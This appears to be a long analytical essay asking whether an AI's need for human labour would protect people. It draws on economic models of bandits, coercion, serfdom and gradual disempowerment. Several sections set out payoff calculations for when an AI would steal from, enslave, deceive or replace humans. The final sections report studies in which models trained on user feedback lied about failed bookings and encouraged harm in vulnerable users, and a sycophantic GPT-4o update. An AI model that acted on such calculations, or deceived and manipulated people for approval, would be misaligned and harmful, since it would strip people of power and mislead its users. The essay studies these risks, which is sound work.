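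Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's account treats human rulers as something like profit-maximisers, whereas actual stationary bandits included Stalin and Mao. This objection is weaker against Thompson. He argues that almost any final goal gives an AI a reason to pursue it with as few resources as possible, so a paperclip-maximiser should avoid waste more reliably than a dictator would. But it would also try to reduce anything else that stood between it and paperclips, including the danger that people would switch it off. If keeping people poor and disorganised made it safer, it might accept some loss of zinc.

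Thompson's model also addresses survival only indirectly, because the AI can steal people's output but has no separate option to kill them. We can add that option by setting *s* to zero, since killing people ends their zinc production. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold for δ falls to 0.6, so killing is slightly less attractive to the AI than stealing was, as the dependence argument predicts. But killing everyone might also free land and energy that people were using. If these were worth another 300 to the AI, it would gain 400 at once and would need a δ of at least 0.9 to prefer taxing.

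Thompson also treats humanity as a single player, so the AI would have the same reason for restraint even if the whole tax came from a small part of the population. Olson's ruler has a reason to protect every subject only because every subject pays taxes.

### Sanctions, rivals and payment in advance

In Thompson's other cases, people can act too. In the mildest, a government is still strong enough to punish the AI. The AI first chooses to trade or steal, and people then decide whether to impose a sanction, such as a fine, a limit on its electricity or computing power, or the loss of its internet access. The AI would rather trade than be punished for stealing, but it would rather steal if it could go unpunished, so its choice depends on whether it expects people to impose the sanction.

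People will punish the AI only if they would lose less by punishing it than they lose from the theft. If the stolen zinc was worth 10 to them and they would lose 15 by punishing the AI, they are better off doing nothing, and the AI can predict this and steal. Thompson concludes that people might sensibly tolerate some theft, much as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would take too many resources. By the same reasoning, an AI would benefit from stealing amounts too small to be worth punishing.

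Next he supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. Each AI has a monopoly on theft in its own area, and people can respond to theft by moving some of their zinc production to an area where the AI takes less. An AI can now "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. Its choice has the same form as before, with *T* as the amount it skims and *s* as what it gets after people have fled. With the earlier figures, it skims if δ is at least 0.67.

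In this case people can credibly threaten to leave, because they would lose less by leaving than by staying to be robbed every period. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft". It limits how much each AI can take, but people only choose which AI will take from them, and the AI still never trades. The market protects people only if they can leave and take their productive capacity with them. A chip engineer can take much of her knowledge to another country, but a zinc miner can't take the mine. Thompson acknowledges that people would lose this protection if they could not flee, if the AIs colluded or if one AI became much stronger than the rest.

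His bleakest case is an AI that gets only one chance to take from people and so has no stake in their future output. This might happen if many AIs had insecure claims to the same zinc. If people produce a large surplus, the AI steals it. So they produce only enough for their own use, which leaves too little to be worth stealing. They offer to make more if the AI pays first, and the AI can't steal this extra zinc because it doesn't exist yet.

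The AI then decides whether to pay people or to leave them alone and look elsewhere. Because the AI has to wait for its zinc, Thompson discounts the gain from trade by another patience factor, β. If trade is worth *E* and leaving people alone is worth *I*, the AI pays when β*E* ≥ *I*. For example, if *E* is 50 and *I* is 30, the AI pays as long as β is at least 0.6. People keep their side of the bargain because the AI would otherwise come back and take what little they had.

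In the last game, people get their highest payoff if the AI is patient enough to pay, while under taxation they take a loss. Thompson nevertheless says that they are worse off in the last game than under an AI that taxes them. The payoffs differ because people move first in the last game and can refuse to produce a surplus, which they cannot do in the taxation game. The AI's strength does not explain the difference, because it is far too strong to punish in both games.

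Thompson bases this case on a game that Peter Leeson devised in *Trading with Bandits* (2007) to explain how villagers in west central Africa managed to trade with armed caravans in the later nineteenth century. A typical caravan had about 70 or 80 people. The traders controlled the supply of guns, and after a raid they could escape to the coast, where villagers were unlikely to find them. Governments had little power to intervene.

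According to reports by about 20 European travellers, the villagers protected themselves by keeping few valuable goods in stock. They left rubber in the forest and hunted elephants for ivory only after a trader had paid. Traders usually paid in cloth, alcohol or tobacco, then waited months or years for delivery. The villagers consumed these goods before anyone could take them back. The debt turned the villagers from targets into what Leeson calls "productive assets", because a trader who was owed ivory needed them alive and well and had a reason to stop other caravans from attacking them.

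But payment in advance did little to stop traders who wanted slaves, because a village's inhabitants, unlike its unharvested rubber, were already there to be taken. Leeson finds few mentions of such credit in the first half of the century and many in the second half, after Angola had banned the slave trade in 1836 and abolished slavery in 1858. Traders could also seize people over unpaid debts. When one chief could not repay a trader named Hassani, Hassani took ten men and ten goats.

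An AI would have no reason to pay for anything it could take, including everything people have already written down. It would pay in advance only for future work, such as next year's discoveries or judgements nobody has made yet. The price might also be low. Leeson points out that a caravan with no competitors could have paid villagers barely more than they would get by refusing to trade. In the villages he studied, competition often kept prices up, and one traveller complained that people already had so much cloth that they would sell him nothing or asked more than he could afford.

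### What if the AI can force people to work?

In the payment-in-advance game, the AI can steal, trade or leave people alone, but it cannot order them to produce zinc and hurt them if they refuse. This is a strange limit for an AI too powerful for any government to punish. People threaten to produce only what they need to live, but the AI could respond by threatening to take that too.

Suppose the AI could instead force people to work, which would be worth *F* to it now, after the cost of guarding and feeding them. In the earlier example trade was worth 50. If β is 0.9, paying in advance is worth 45 to the AI, so it will pay only if *F* is below 45. People's threat to withhold output therefore protects them when force works badly or costs a lot, and the fact that the output does not exist yet is not enough by itself.

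Leeson's traders found force hard to use because they were always on the move and could not stay in each village to supervise. Leeson presents credit as less burdensome for the stronger side than setting up a government over the weaker one. Olson similarly suggests that early hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own needs to support guards. Guarding might be easy for an AI, since the head cameras and earpieces in Cotra's example of a thousand unskilled helpers would let it supervise people as easily as instruct them. Some people would still refuse and accept the punishment, so the threat to withhold would sometimes be real, but the game does not show that it would usually succeed.

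Forced labour also weakens the case for taxation. The AI taxes because output would collapse from 100 to 10 if it took everything, since people would have no reason to work. If force kept later output at 35, stealing would be worth 415 at a δ of 0.9, while taxing would still be worth 400. Stealing would be worth more even though forced workers produced less than the tax would have brought in, because the AI would have taken an extra 60 at the start. If they produced as much as the tax would have brought in, the AI would prefer stealing however patient it was.

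Thompson accepts that the AI could be a rational slave-owner, but argues that self-interest would still protect people from gratuitous cruelty, because harming them would reduce the value the AI could extract from them in the long run. That may be true of gratuitous cruelty, but an owner who finds that beatings raise output has a reason to beat people. Thompson could therefore be right that people would survive, even if most people would regard the outcome as a catastrophe.

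### What if the AI can replace people?

Thompson explains in a footnote why a superintelligence would want people to make zinc even if it could make zinc better itself. Its processing power might be worth more on interstellar engineering, while people have less valuable things to do with their time. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which explains why a surgeon who types faster than her secretary may still employ one. But the surgeon can't operate and type at once, and she can't build a machine that types for less than the secretary's wage. An AI might be able to build simple machines that mine zinc without using much of its processing power. Whether it still wanted people to make zinc would then depend on what else it could do with the land and electricity they use.

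Thompson's model does not include replacement, but it is easy to add. Suppose the AI can give up 100 once to build machines, which take over the land and power that people had used to make zinc. It receives nothing in the period when it builds them and *R* = 50 in every later period. Replacement is then worth −100 + 50δ/(1 − δ). The other figures are unchanged, and the values in the table are exact.

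| δ | Steal | Tax | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | −50 |
| 0.8 | 140 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 | 350 |
| 0.95 | 290 | 800 | 850 |
| 0.99 | 1,090 | 4,000 | 4,850 |

An impatient AI steals, a moderately patient one taxes, and a very patient one replaces people. If *K* is the cost of building the machines, replacement is at least as good as taxing when

δ(*R* + *K*) ≥ *T* + *K*.

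With these figures, δ must be at least 140/150, or about 0.93. Taxing is the best choice only between 0.67 and 0.93.

Thompson relies on patience to protect people, because a patient AI cares about the output it would lose by robbing them. But a patient AI also cares more about the extra 10 that the machines would bring in each period, and is more willing to pay to build them. A patient enough AI will replace people if the machines yield more than 40, but at 40 or less, no amount of patience would make replacement better than taxing. This would matter most for the kind of AI Thompson thinks likely, which has no natural lifespan and most of its existence ahead of it.

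The example assumes that the AI takes nothing from people while it builds the machines, which makes replacing them less worthwhile. If it first seized everything they had, the 100 it took would cover the cost of the machines. Replacement would then be worth 450 at a δ of 0.9, more than the 400 from taxing, and taxing would be best only for δ between 0.67 and 0.8. Cheaper machines would have a similar effect. If they cost 20 to build and the AI seized nothing, replacement would be worth 430 at the same δ.

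The example also understates the case for keeping people, because it assumes that the AI can't use both people and machines. If it had plenty of spare land and power, it could build the machines and keep taxing people. It would then have a reason to remove people only when machines could make better use of what people were using. An optimist could reasonably hope that this would take a long time. But it would require only that machines yield somewhat more than people do, after subtracting the resources needed to build and run them, which doesn't take a godlike AI.

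The AI could tax people for decades, use the proceeds to improve its machines, and replace people once that served it better than taxing them. Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could do without human labour, but an AI could find it worthwhile to replace most workers well before it could replace all of them. It might treat people well in the meantime whether it planned to keep them or replace them, so good treatment would not show that it would go on needing them.

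Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can't impose credible sanctions, can't leave, and face a short-sighted AI. But if an AI can replace what people provide, they can lose everything even if it isn't short-sighted.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI. He argues that it would have little reason to steal from people but might still harm them as a side effect of pursuing its goals, as a factory harms its neighbours by polluting their river. The economist Ronald Coase's work explains how the neighbours might pay the factory to pollute less. Thompson suggests that people could likewise bribe the AI to limit the damage, provided that the terms were cheap enough to define and enforce. He adds that the greater the harm, the greater people's incentive to find a way to pay.

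That incentive does not give people anything more to offer. Thompson's self-sufficient AI is indifferent to the resources people hold, so it is unclear what they could bribe it with. If people did have something it wanted, an AI too strong to punish could take it, unless it was future work that the AI could not force them to do.

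## When does being needed give people power?

If an AI wanted future work from people and could not force them to do it, it would have to offer them something in return. People would then have leverage, the power that comes from being able to withhold what another party needs. People would not necessarily have leverage over every AI that needed them, because an AI might be able to force them to work, as many masters did with the slaves they needed.

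The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave the tempting thought its simplest form. He argued that nobody is powerful in general, only powerful over someone in particular, and that this power comes from the other party's dependence:

*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A)

A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something A can provide, and falls as B can more easily get it elsewhere. Emerson imagines two children who have only each other to play with and so take turns. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with the first but not the second. The first child now has an alternative and slowly begins to get his way, although the second is as good a playmate as before.

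By this rule, an AI's dependence on people gives them some power over it. But dependence usually runs in both directions, so Emerson wrote the rule as a pair of equations. People might depend on the AI to run their hospitals, banks and power grid. Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 10, the AI's dependence on people is 6 and people's dependence on the AI is 9. The AI needs people a great deal, but it still has a power advantage of 3, in Emerson's terms. If robots later cut the AI's dependence to 2, its advantage grows to 7, even if people work as well as ever.

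Force makes the rule even less reassuring. Emerson thought dependence covered nearly every kind of power, and threats fit his definition fairly well, since someone held at gunpoint depends on the gunman for her life. So if the AI threatens people, they depend on it more. Force can also let the AI get what it needs from people without giving them power over it. A plantation owner depended on his slaves' labour but not on their agreement, because he could force them to work.

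Emerson also describes how an unequal relationship can become more comfortable without becoming more equal. In a process he calls cost reduction, the weaker party changes its values until the stronger party's demands stop hurting. He suggests this might explain why members of low castes sometimes submit to a loss of freedom without apparent pain. People who adapted to an AI this way might feel free, but the AI would have as much power over them as before.

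### The conditions for leverage

Suppose people refuse to work until an AI grants some demand, such as leaving their governments alone. The AI can give in, put up with the refusal, force people to work, fool them into working, or replace them. It will give in only if that sets back its goals less than each of the alternatives would. So people can't win any concession that would set the AI back more than its least damaging alternative. If people work less well when forced, that counts as part of the setback from using force.

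If an AI would lose 100 units of value when people refused to help, 60 by forcing them, 40 by deceiving them and 30 by replacing them, people could win concessions worth at most 30, because the AI would replace them rather than concede more. If its need for them grew tenfold, so that it would lose 1,000 from a refusal, they could still win at most 30. An optimist who shows that an AI would need people very badly has shown only that its loss from a refusal would be large.

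People therefore have leverage only if five things are true:

1. They can withhold the input.
2. They know that it matters to the AI.
3. Enough of them can act together.
4. The AI cannot cheaply force or fool them.
5. The AI has no ready substitute.

The first condition fails for anything people have already written and for most of what an AI could learn by watching them. People could behave oddly on purpose, but few would keep that up for long. They could more easily withhold a repair, an invention or an answer to a question.

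The second condition can fail because people rarely see a whole supply chain. Workers at a quartz mine may not know that chip production on another continent would stop without them, and an AI would gain nothing by telling them. The children in Emerson's playground learn who depends on whom only gradually, through disappointments and small concessions.

The number of people who must join a refusal depends on how many could do the job. If *N* people can do it and the AI needs *m* of them, a refusal hurts the AI only when more than *N* − *m* people take part. Suppose 50 million people have the necessary training and the AI needs 40 million. A strike then needs more than 10 million workers, or one in five. Now suppose the AI needs only Cotra's thousand helpers, and cameras and earpieces let any of five billion adults do the work. All but 999 of them would have to refuse. People can therefore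 lose most of their bargaining power while the AI still needs some of them. If the odd jobs were as scattered as Lee expects, a small crew at a remote mine might still be able to strike effectively, at least until the AI could bring in someone else.

Emerson distinguishes this kind of joint action from having other friends. If the two weaker children in a trio start playing together, each has an alternative to the strongest child, but they still bargain with that child separately. In a coalition, they bargain as if they were one person. Emerson's example is Marx's call for the workers of the world to unite. Strikes are hard to organize because a striker goes hungry whether or not the strike succeeds, while someone who keeps working shares in whatever the strikers win.

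Forcing people to work goes badly when nobody can easily check the result, which is a problem for anyone who imprisons specialists. In Thompson's games, people had some bargaining power if they could flee to a rival AI or demand payment in advance, but only because the AI could not easily hold them and make them work.

People could also try to make an AI want more from them. Emerson observes that groups keep their most valuable members by giving them prestige, which those members often want badly and the group can easily give. The same might work on an AI whose training had left it wanting approval. However, the AI would have no reason to make concessions for approval if it could get it just as well by frightening or fooling people.

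### How employers choose between wages and force

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, work out how much force an employer will use. Their model has one employer and one worker to begin with, and these are its main variables:

- *a* is the worker's effort, measured as the chance, between 0 and 1, that the work succeeds.
- *x* is the output if it succeeds and *P* is the price of that output, so success is worth *Px* to the employer.
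- *g*, for "guns", is the amount of coercion. It stands for guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and anything else that makes it worse to refuse the job.
- *ηχ*(*g*) is what the coercion costs the employer. This cost rises faster and faster as *g* increases, and *η* is high where laws or technology make coercion difficult.
- *ū* is the worker's outside option, meaning how well off she would be if she got away unharmed.

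A worker who refuses suffers *g* before she escapes, so refusing is worth *ū* − *g* to her. The employer sees whether the work succeeds but not how hard she tried, so he pays a wage after success and can punish her after failure. He sets both so that the job is worth exactly as much to her as refusing it. She ends up with *ū* − *g* even if nobody fires a gun, because the threat alone lowers the wage she will accept.

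Each extra unit of coercion lets the employer cut the wage for success by one unit. Because he pays that wage only when the work succeeds, the extra unit saves him *a* on average. He adds coercion until the next unit would cost as much as it saves:

*ηχ*′(*g*) = *a*

Here *χ*′(*g*) is the rate at which *χ* rises as *g* increases. If, for example, *χ*(*g*) is *g*²/2 and *η* is 0.1, then *g* = 10*a*. An employer who wants effort of 0.5 uses 5 units of coercion, and one who wants 0.8 uses 8. If the outside option is 10, the first employer's worker ends up with 5 and the second's with 2.

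In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, when a worker's output becomes more valuable, the employer wants more effort from her and so uses more coercion. They conclude that a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer. This counts against the hope that people could protect themselves by becoming more useful, because more useful workers in the model are worse off.

A better outside option has the opposite effect. Suppose *ū* rises from 10 to 12 and the employer, who now has to pay more for each success, settles for effort of 0.7 instead of 0.8. Coercion falls from 8 to 7, so the worker gets 5 instead of 2. She gains 3 although her outside option improved by only 2. Acemoglu and Wolitzky infer that coerced workers have reason to learn skills they could use elsewhere, and even to sabotage their employer's equipment.

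The value of escape also depends on where a runaway is likely to end up:

*ū* = *ũ* − *γG*/(1 − *γ*)

In this equation *ũ* is what a worker gets in the part of the economy that does not use force, *G* is the average level of coercion, and *γ* is the chance that a runaway ends up with another coercive employer. If *ũ* is 12 and *G* is 2, the outside option is worth 11.5 when *γ* is 0.2 but only 4 when *γ* is 0.8.

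When labour becomes scarce, less output reaches the market, so its price rises and a successful worker becomes more valuable to a coercive employer. But free employers also pay more, so escape becomes more attractive. Whether coercion increases depends on the gap *Px* − *ũ*. Coercion goes up if scarcity directly raises the value of a worker's output by more than it raises the free wage, and goes down if it raises the free wage by more.

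If an AI ruled everywhere, people would have no independent employers to flee to. A shortage of workers could then make coercing them more valuable to the AI without giving them better alternatives.

The model also depends on the employer being unable to observe effort. If he could observe it and dictate how hard people worked, each unit of coercion would save him a full unit of expected pay, as long as there was pay left to cut. He would then choose *g* so that *ηχ*′(*g*) = 1, which in the example means 10 units of coercion whatever the worker's output or outside option. A better outside option would still raise her pay but would no longer reduce the coercion. An AI that watched its workers through head cameras might come close to having this control over effort.

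Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that coercion always reduces the combined welfare of the employer and the worker, because the employer spends resources just to shift income from the worker to himself. He uses it anyway because he gets the benefit and the worker bears most of the loss. An AI could similarly understand that coercion was wasteful and still choose it. But the basic model assumes that punishment costs the employer nothing. If punishing people injured them or provoked them to break machines, an AI would have more reason to pay them instead.

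### Scarce workers after the Black Death

The economist Domar (1969) had argued earlier, in *The Causes of Slavery*, that scarce labour makes it worthwhile to own people. Where good land is plentiful, peasants can farm for themselves, so an employer has to pay them nearly everything they produce, which leaves no rent for a landowner who does not work. Domar concluded that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and idle landowners, but never all three.

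His main example is Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The government was fighting long wars and paid its soldiers with land, which was worth little without peasants to farm it. Many peasants were leaving for newly conquered territory along the Volga. Landowners competed fiercely for those who stayed, and the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

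Domar also explains why masters might keep slaves even when free people work better. Let *P*f and *P*s be what a free worker and a slave produce, *W*f the free worker's wage and *W*s the cost of keeping a slave alive. An owner gains by employing free workers only if

*P*f − *P*s > *W*f − *W*s.

Suppose a free worker produces goods worth 100 and is paid 50, while a slave produces goods worth 70 and costs 30 to keep. Free labour produces 30 more and costs 20 more, so the owner does better with free workers. If scarcity raises the wage to 70, free labour costs 40 more and he prefers slaves, even though they still produce less. An optimist who expects an AI to free people because they would work better has to show that the improvement would be worth more to the AI than the extra that free people would demand.

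The Black Death, which reached England in 1348, should have been a good test of Domar's hypothesis. It left Europe with the same land and far fewer people to work it. Yet English serfdom did not revive. Historians such as Michael Postan argued that the deaths helped the surviving serfs, who could move to vacant farms or find work in town. Domar conceded that his hypothesis did little to explain why serfdom had not revived. He suggested that some English landowners had lost a larger share of their peasants than others. Those with the greatest losses wanted peasants to be free to move, so that they could attract new ones, while those with the smallest losses wanted to stop them from moving.

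In Russia, too, the great magnates favoured letting peasants move freely while they could attract them from other landowners, and the peasants lost these allies when the magnates' power declined. Workers therefore fare better when their masters compete for them than when the masters unite. Copies of a single AI might unite much more easily than medieval landlords did.

The historian Robert Brenner rejected both explanations in 1976. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) recounts his argument that labour became scarce across the continent after the plague, but serfdom declined in some societies and intensified in others. He concluded that scarcity explained neither result and that class struggle decided the outcome.

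Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that scarcity could have had opposite effects in different places. Western peasants had towns to escape to, so the plague may have improved their alternatives more than it raised the value of their work to a lord. In the east, towns were few and weak, while western buyers wanted eastern grain. Some invented figures show how the same shortage could produce both results:

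| | Value of success (*Px*) | Free wage (*ũ*) | Gap | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 20 | 8 | 12 | – |
| After it, with strong towns | 22 | 14 | 8 | falls |
| After it, with weak towns and grain exports | 28 | 10 | 18 | rises |

This reading would explain Brenner's contrast, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky present it only as plausible and do not measure either effect. Klein and colleagues say that the data needed to compare countries in this way have not survived. The dates also make the plague a weak explanation for eastern serfdom. In Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, landlords were already using forced labour by 1350. They demanded more of it over the next half-century, but the nobility's victory in a civil war in 1435 brought another increase, and between 1450 and 1500 parliament passed laws restricting migration. The demands grew again during the Thirty Years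 War of 1618–1648. Politics and war clearly played a large part, as Brenner would expect.

Klein and colleagues use data from 1757 to test Domar's idea within Bohemia, where every village had much the same institutions. Landlords and village communities controlled farm sizes and the number of households so tightly that land per worker differed from village to village and changed little over time. Fewer than 0.5% of country people were legally free, and the state made landlords return runaway serfs.

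Klein and colleagues found that landlords extracted more forced labour from serfs where workers were scarcer. This was not obvious in advance, because serfs with more land had more to do on their own farms, so they wanted higher wages for extra work and had more reason to dodge forced labour. The researchers describe the effect as neither huge nor trivial. It was much larger when they also counted the work of the serfs' animals, and it weakened as the amount of land per worker rose.

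These villages are a good test of what masters do when the law already blocks most ways of leaving, but they are much less informative about places where people could leave. Evidence from elsewhere is divided. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention a study of nineteenth-century Britain that fits Domar's view that higher demand for labour encourages coercion. European colonists also introduced slavery on Caribbean islands whose populations had collapsed. But Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson had earlier found that Europeans were more likely to set up coercive institutions where people were plentiful.

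So labor scarcity does not reliably free or enslave people. If an AI could return runaways as efficiently as the Bohemian state did, the villages Klein and colleagues studied are probably a better guide than fourteenth-century England.

### Do rulers have to listen to taxpayers?

Modern states rely on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this reliance explains much of why governments serve their citizens. A state that needs an educated workforce has a reason to fund schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police force, and they may refuse an order.

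Olson's stationary bandit taxes people without giving them any say, so a ruler's need for revenue is not enough to bring representation. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued in 1985 that representation depends on whether the taxed wealth can be moved. A ruler can tax land whether or not the owner agrees, because land stays where it is. Owners of movable wealth can hide it or take it abroad, so the ruler may raise more money by giving them influence over policy in return for paying. In this argument, as in the model of coerced labour, people gain power because they can leave.

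Oil can help test the claim, because a government that lives on oil money needs taxpayers less. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, both inside and outside the Middle East, and that exports of other minerals had a similar effect. He also found some evidence that oil-rich governments use low taxes and patronage to weaken demands for democracy, and some that they spend the money on repression.

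Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this result in 2011. Countries with a lot of oil may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, such as their earlier political history, so researchers who compare countries can mistake the effects of those differences for the effects of oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed the same countries over long periods, using records that in some cases went back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian when they came to rely more on natural resources, and some of their results suggested that these countries became less authoritarian.

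Following the same country over time is the better way to measure oil's effect on a government, so Ross's finding gives only weak support to the idea that governments stop listening when they stop needing taxes. But Haber and Menaldo's result is not very reassuring about AI, because no government has yet been able to replace its taxpayers, clerks and soldiers at the same time. Even an oil state still needs people to drill the wells, run the ministries and guard the palace.

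### What happens when institutions stop needing people?

Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could eventually make such replacement possible without any AI planning to seize power. They distinguish two ways people keep large institutions working in their interests. People do this explicitly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do it implicitly, because an economy, state or culture that runs on human labour and thought has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this implicit influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

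In the economy, people earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives companies a reason to produce those things. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep human workers lose business to those that switch to AI. Money then goes to whoever owns or controls the AI, and companies have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

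States face similar pressure because they compete with one another. A government that automates its army and civil service may save money and gain strength, but it also loses soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture changes too. Ideas have always needed living people to spread them, which limited how much a successful idea could harm its believers, but AI systems could keep spreading an idea after it had ruined its human followers.

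Governments could respond by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would reverse the old relationship between states and taxpayers. In Emerson's terms, people would depend more on the state as the state depended less on them. They might live well on these payments for a long time, but if they had lost their other means of influence, they would have little to bargain with when a future government wanted the money, land or electricity for something else. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich but lose influence, and a worse one in which they can no longer afford basic necessities.

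A group can keep its rights after it stops being useful. Many pensioners pay less in tax than they receive, yet democracies do not take away their votes, and in some countries politicians fear them more than any other group. But pensioners live in societies that still run on human work, and the officials and soldiers their governments need are often their children. They also gained their rights as part of a population that was useful as a whole. Their example is therefore much weaker evidence about what would happen if nobody were useful.

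Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues portray people as too passive. Their account contains many feedback loops that speed up the loss of human influence and hardly any that slow it down. He expects people to see what is happening, blame AI companies and organise against them. Institutions also differ, so the European Union might protect workers in ways that the United States does not, and human influence is unlikely to decline in the same way everywhere. He thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause a political upheaval before the technology arrives, and that this "social singularity" could redirect or stop its development.

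This is a fair criticism of the forecast. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution mainly to explain how AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could defeat such movements. But a large movement might form before governments acquire those tools. Companies that gain from AI would also have to persuade many voters to accept losing their jobs.

Jedlička's examples are weaker evidence that people could resist once nobody needed them. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but he acknowledges that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. He also cites the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. They had leverage because the studios still needed scripts. He observes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organise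 than earlier workers were, which is a reason to expect them to have leverage for as long as their skills remain hard to replace.

Bohemian serfs were useful to their landlords for centuries and remained unfree, so usefulness does not guarantee freedom, but this does not show that people could safely stop being useful. The most they can win by refusing to work is the smallest of the four amounts set out earlier, and one of those, the loss a refusal causes, is zero if nobody needs their work. They might still have votes, courts, property or the goodwill of whoever was in charge. But somebody has to count the votes and enforce the court's decisions, and if AI systems did those jobs too, people could not compel compliance by refusing to cooperate.

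People would therefore do best to secure these other protections while their work still matters. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate why they might not with a simple model in which AI gradually takes over every task. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If that happens, people might have the most leverage while their pay is rising and few of them see any reason to strike.

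## Would an AI deceive or manipulate the people it needs?

An AI that could fool people might not have to bargain with them. It could deceive them, which means causing false beliefs to get something. It could also manipulate them, which means steering their beliefs, wishes or choices in ways that bypass or exploit their judgement. Telling people something true that they can check is neither deception nor manipulation, even if it changes their minds.

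How well deception or manipulation would work depends on what the AI needs from people. If it needs their approval, it can get that directly through manipulation. If it needs their labour, it may only have to lie about what the labour is for. But if it needs honest information, it has more to lose by misleading people, because they will repeat its own mistakes back to it.

### Winning approval

An AI that only wants high ratings could get them by manipulating people, just as a student who only wants an A could get it by charming the teacher instead of learning the subject. An AI that wanted the approval people would give if they knew all the facts would have a reason to be honest, but that is hard to train for because people can rate only what they see.

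Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran an early test of how training for ratings can change a model's behaviour. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users, most of them played by the same kind of model. In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another setting, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, and the model learned to give it. The model had already had safety training and behaved well in most settings at first, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

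The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving the other 98% sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no difference from the original model.

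Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to fix the problem, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Filtering out harmful conversations with a second model often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and talked users out of their trips, which is harder to detect. No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated ratings were unrealistic.

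A milder version of the problem reached users the following spring. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. Three days later the company began to withdraw it. The trial users' approval had helped persuade the people who could have held the model back to release it, although nothing suggests that the model was aiming for this.

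Later research makes the users' reaction less surprising. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation.

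In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training to find out when models become so agreeable. Models that had only learned to predict text seldom dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. That further training includes imitating good answers as well as learning from people's preferences, so the result does not show that learning from preferences is the sole cause.

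### What real users rate highly

There is also evidence from real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 without exposing users' private messages to the researchers. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. This concerns one person in one situation, rather than humanity losing the ability to decide its future. But a population in this condition would find it hard to use whatever political power it still had.

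A transcript rarely shows what the user later believed or did, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They found severe potential to distort a person's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% the user seemed to have acted against their own values. The researchers think the last two figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

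Even these small percentages can amount to many conversations. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. The risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average when users had acted or made value judgements against their own values. Users expressed regret in many of these conversations, for example after they sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then felt that the words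 were not theirs.

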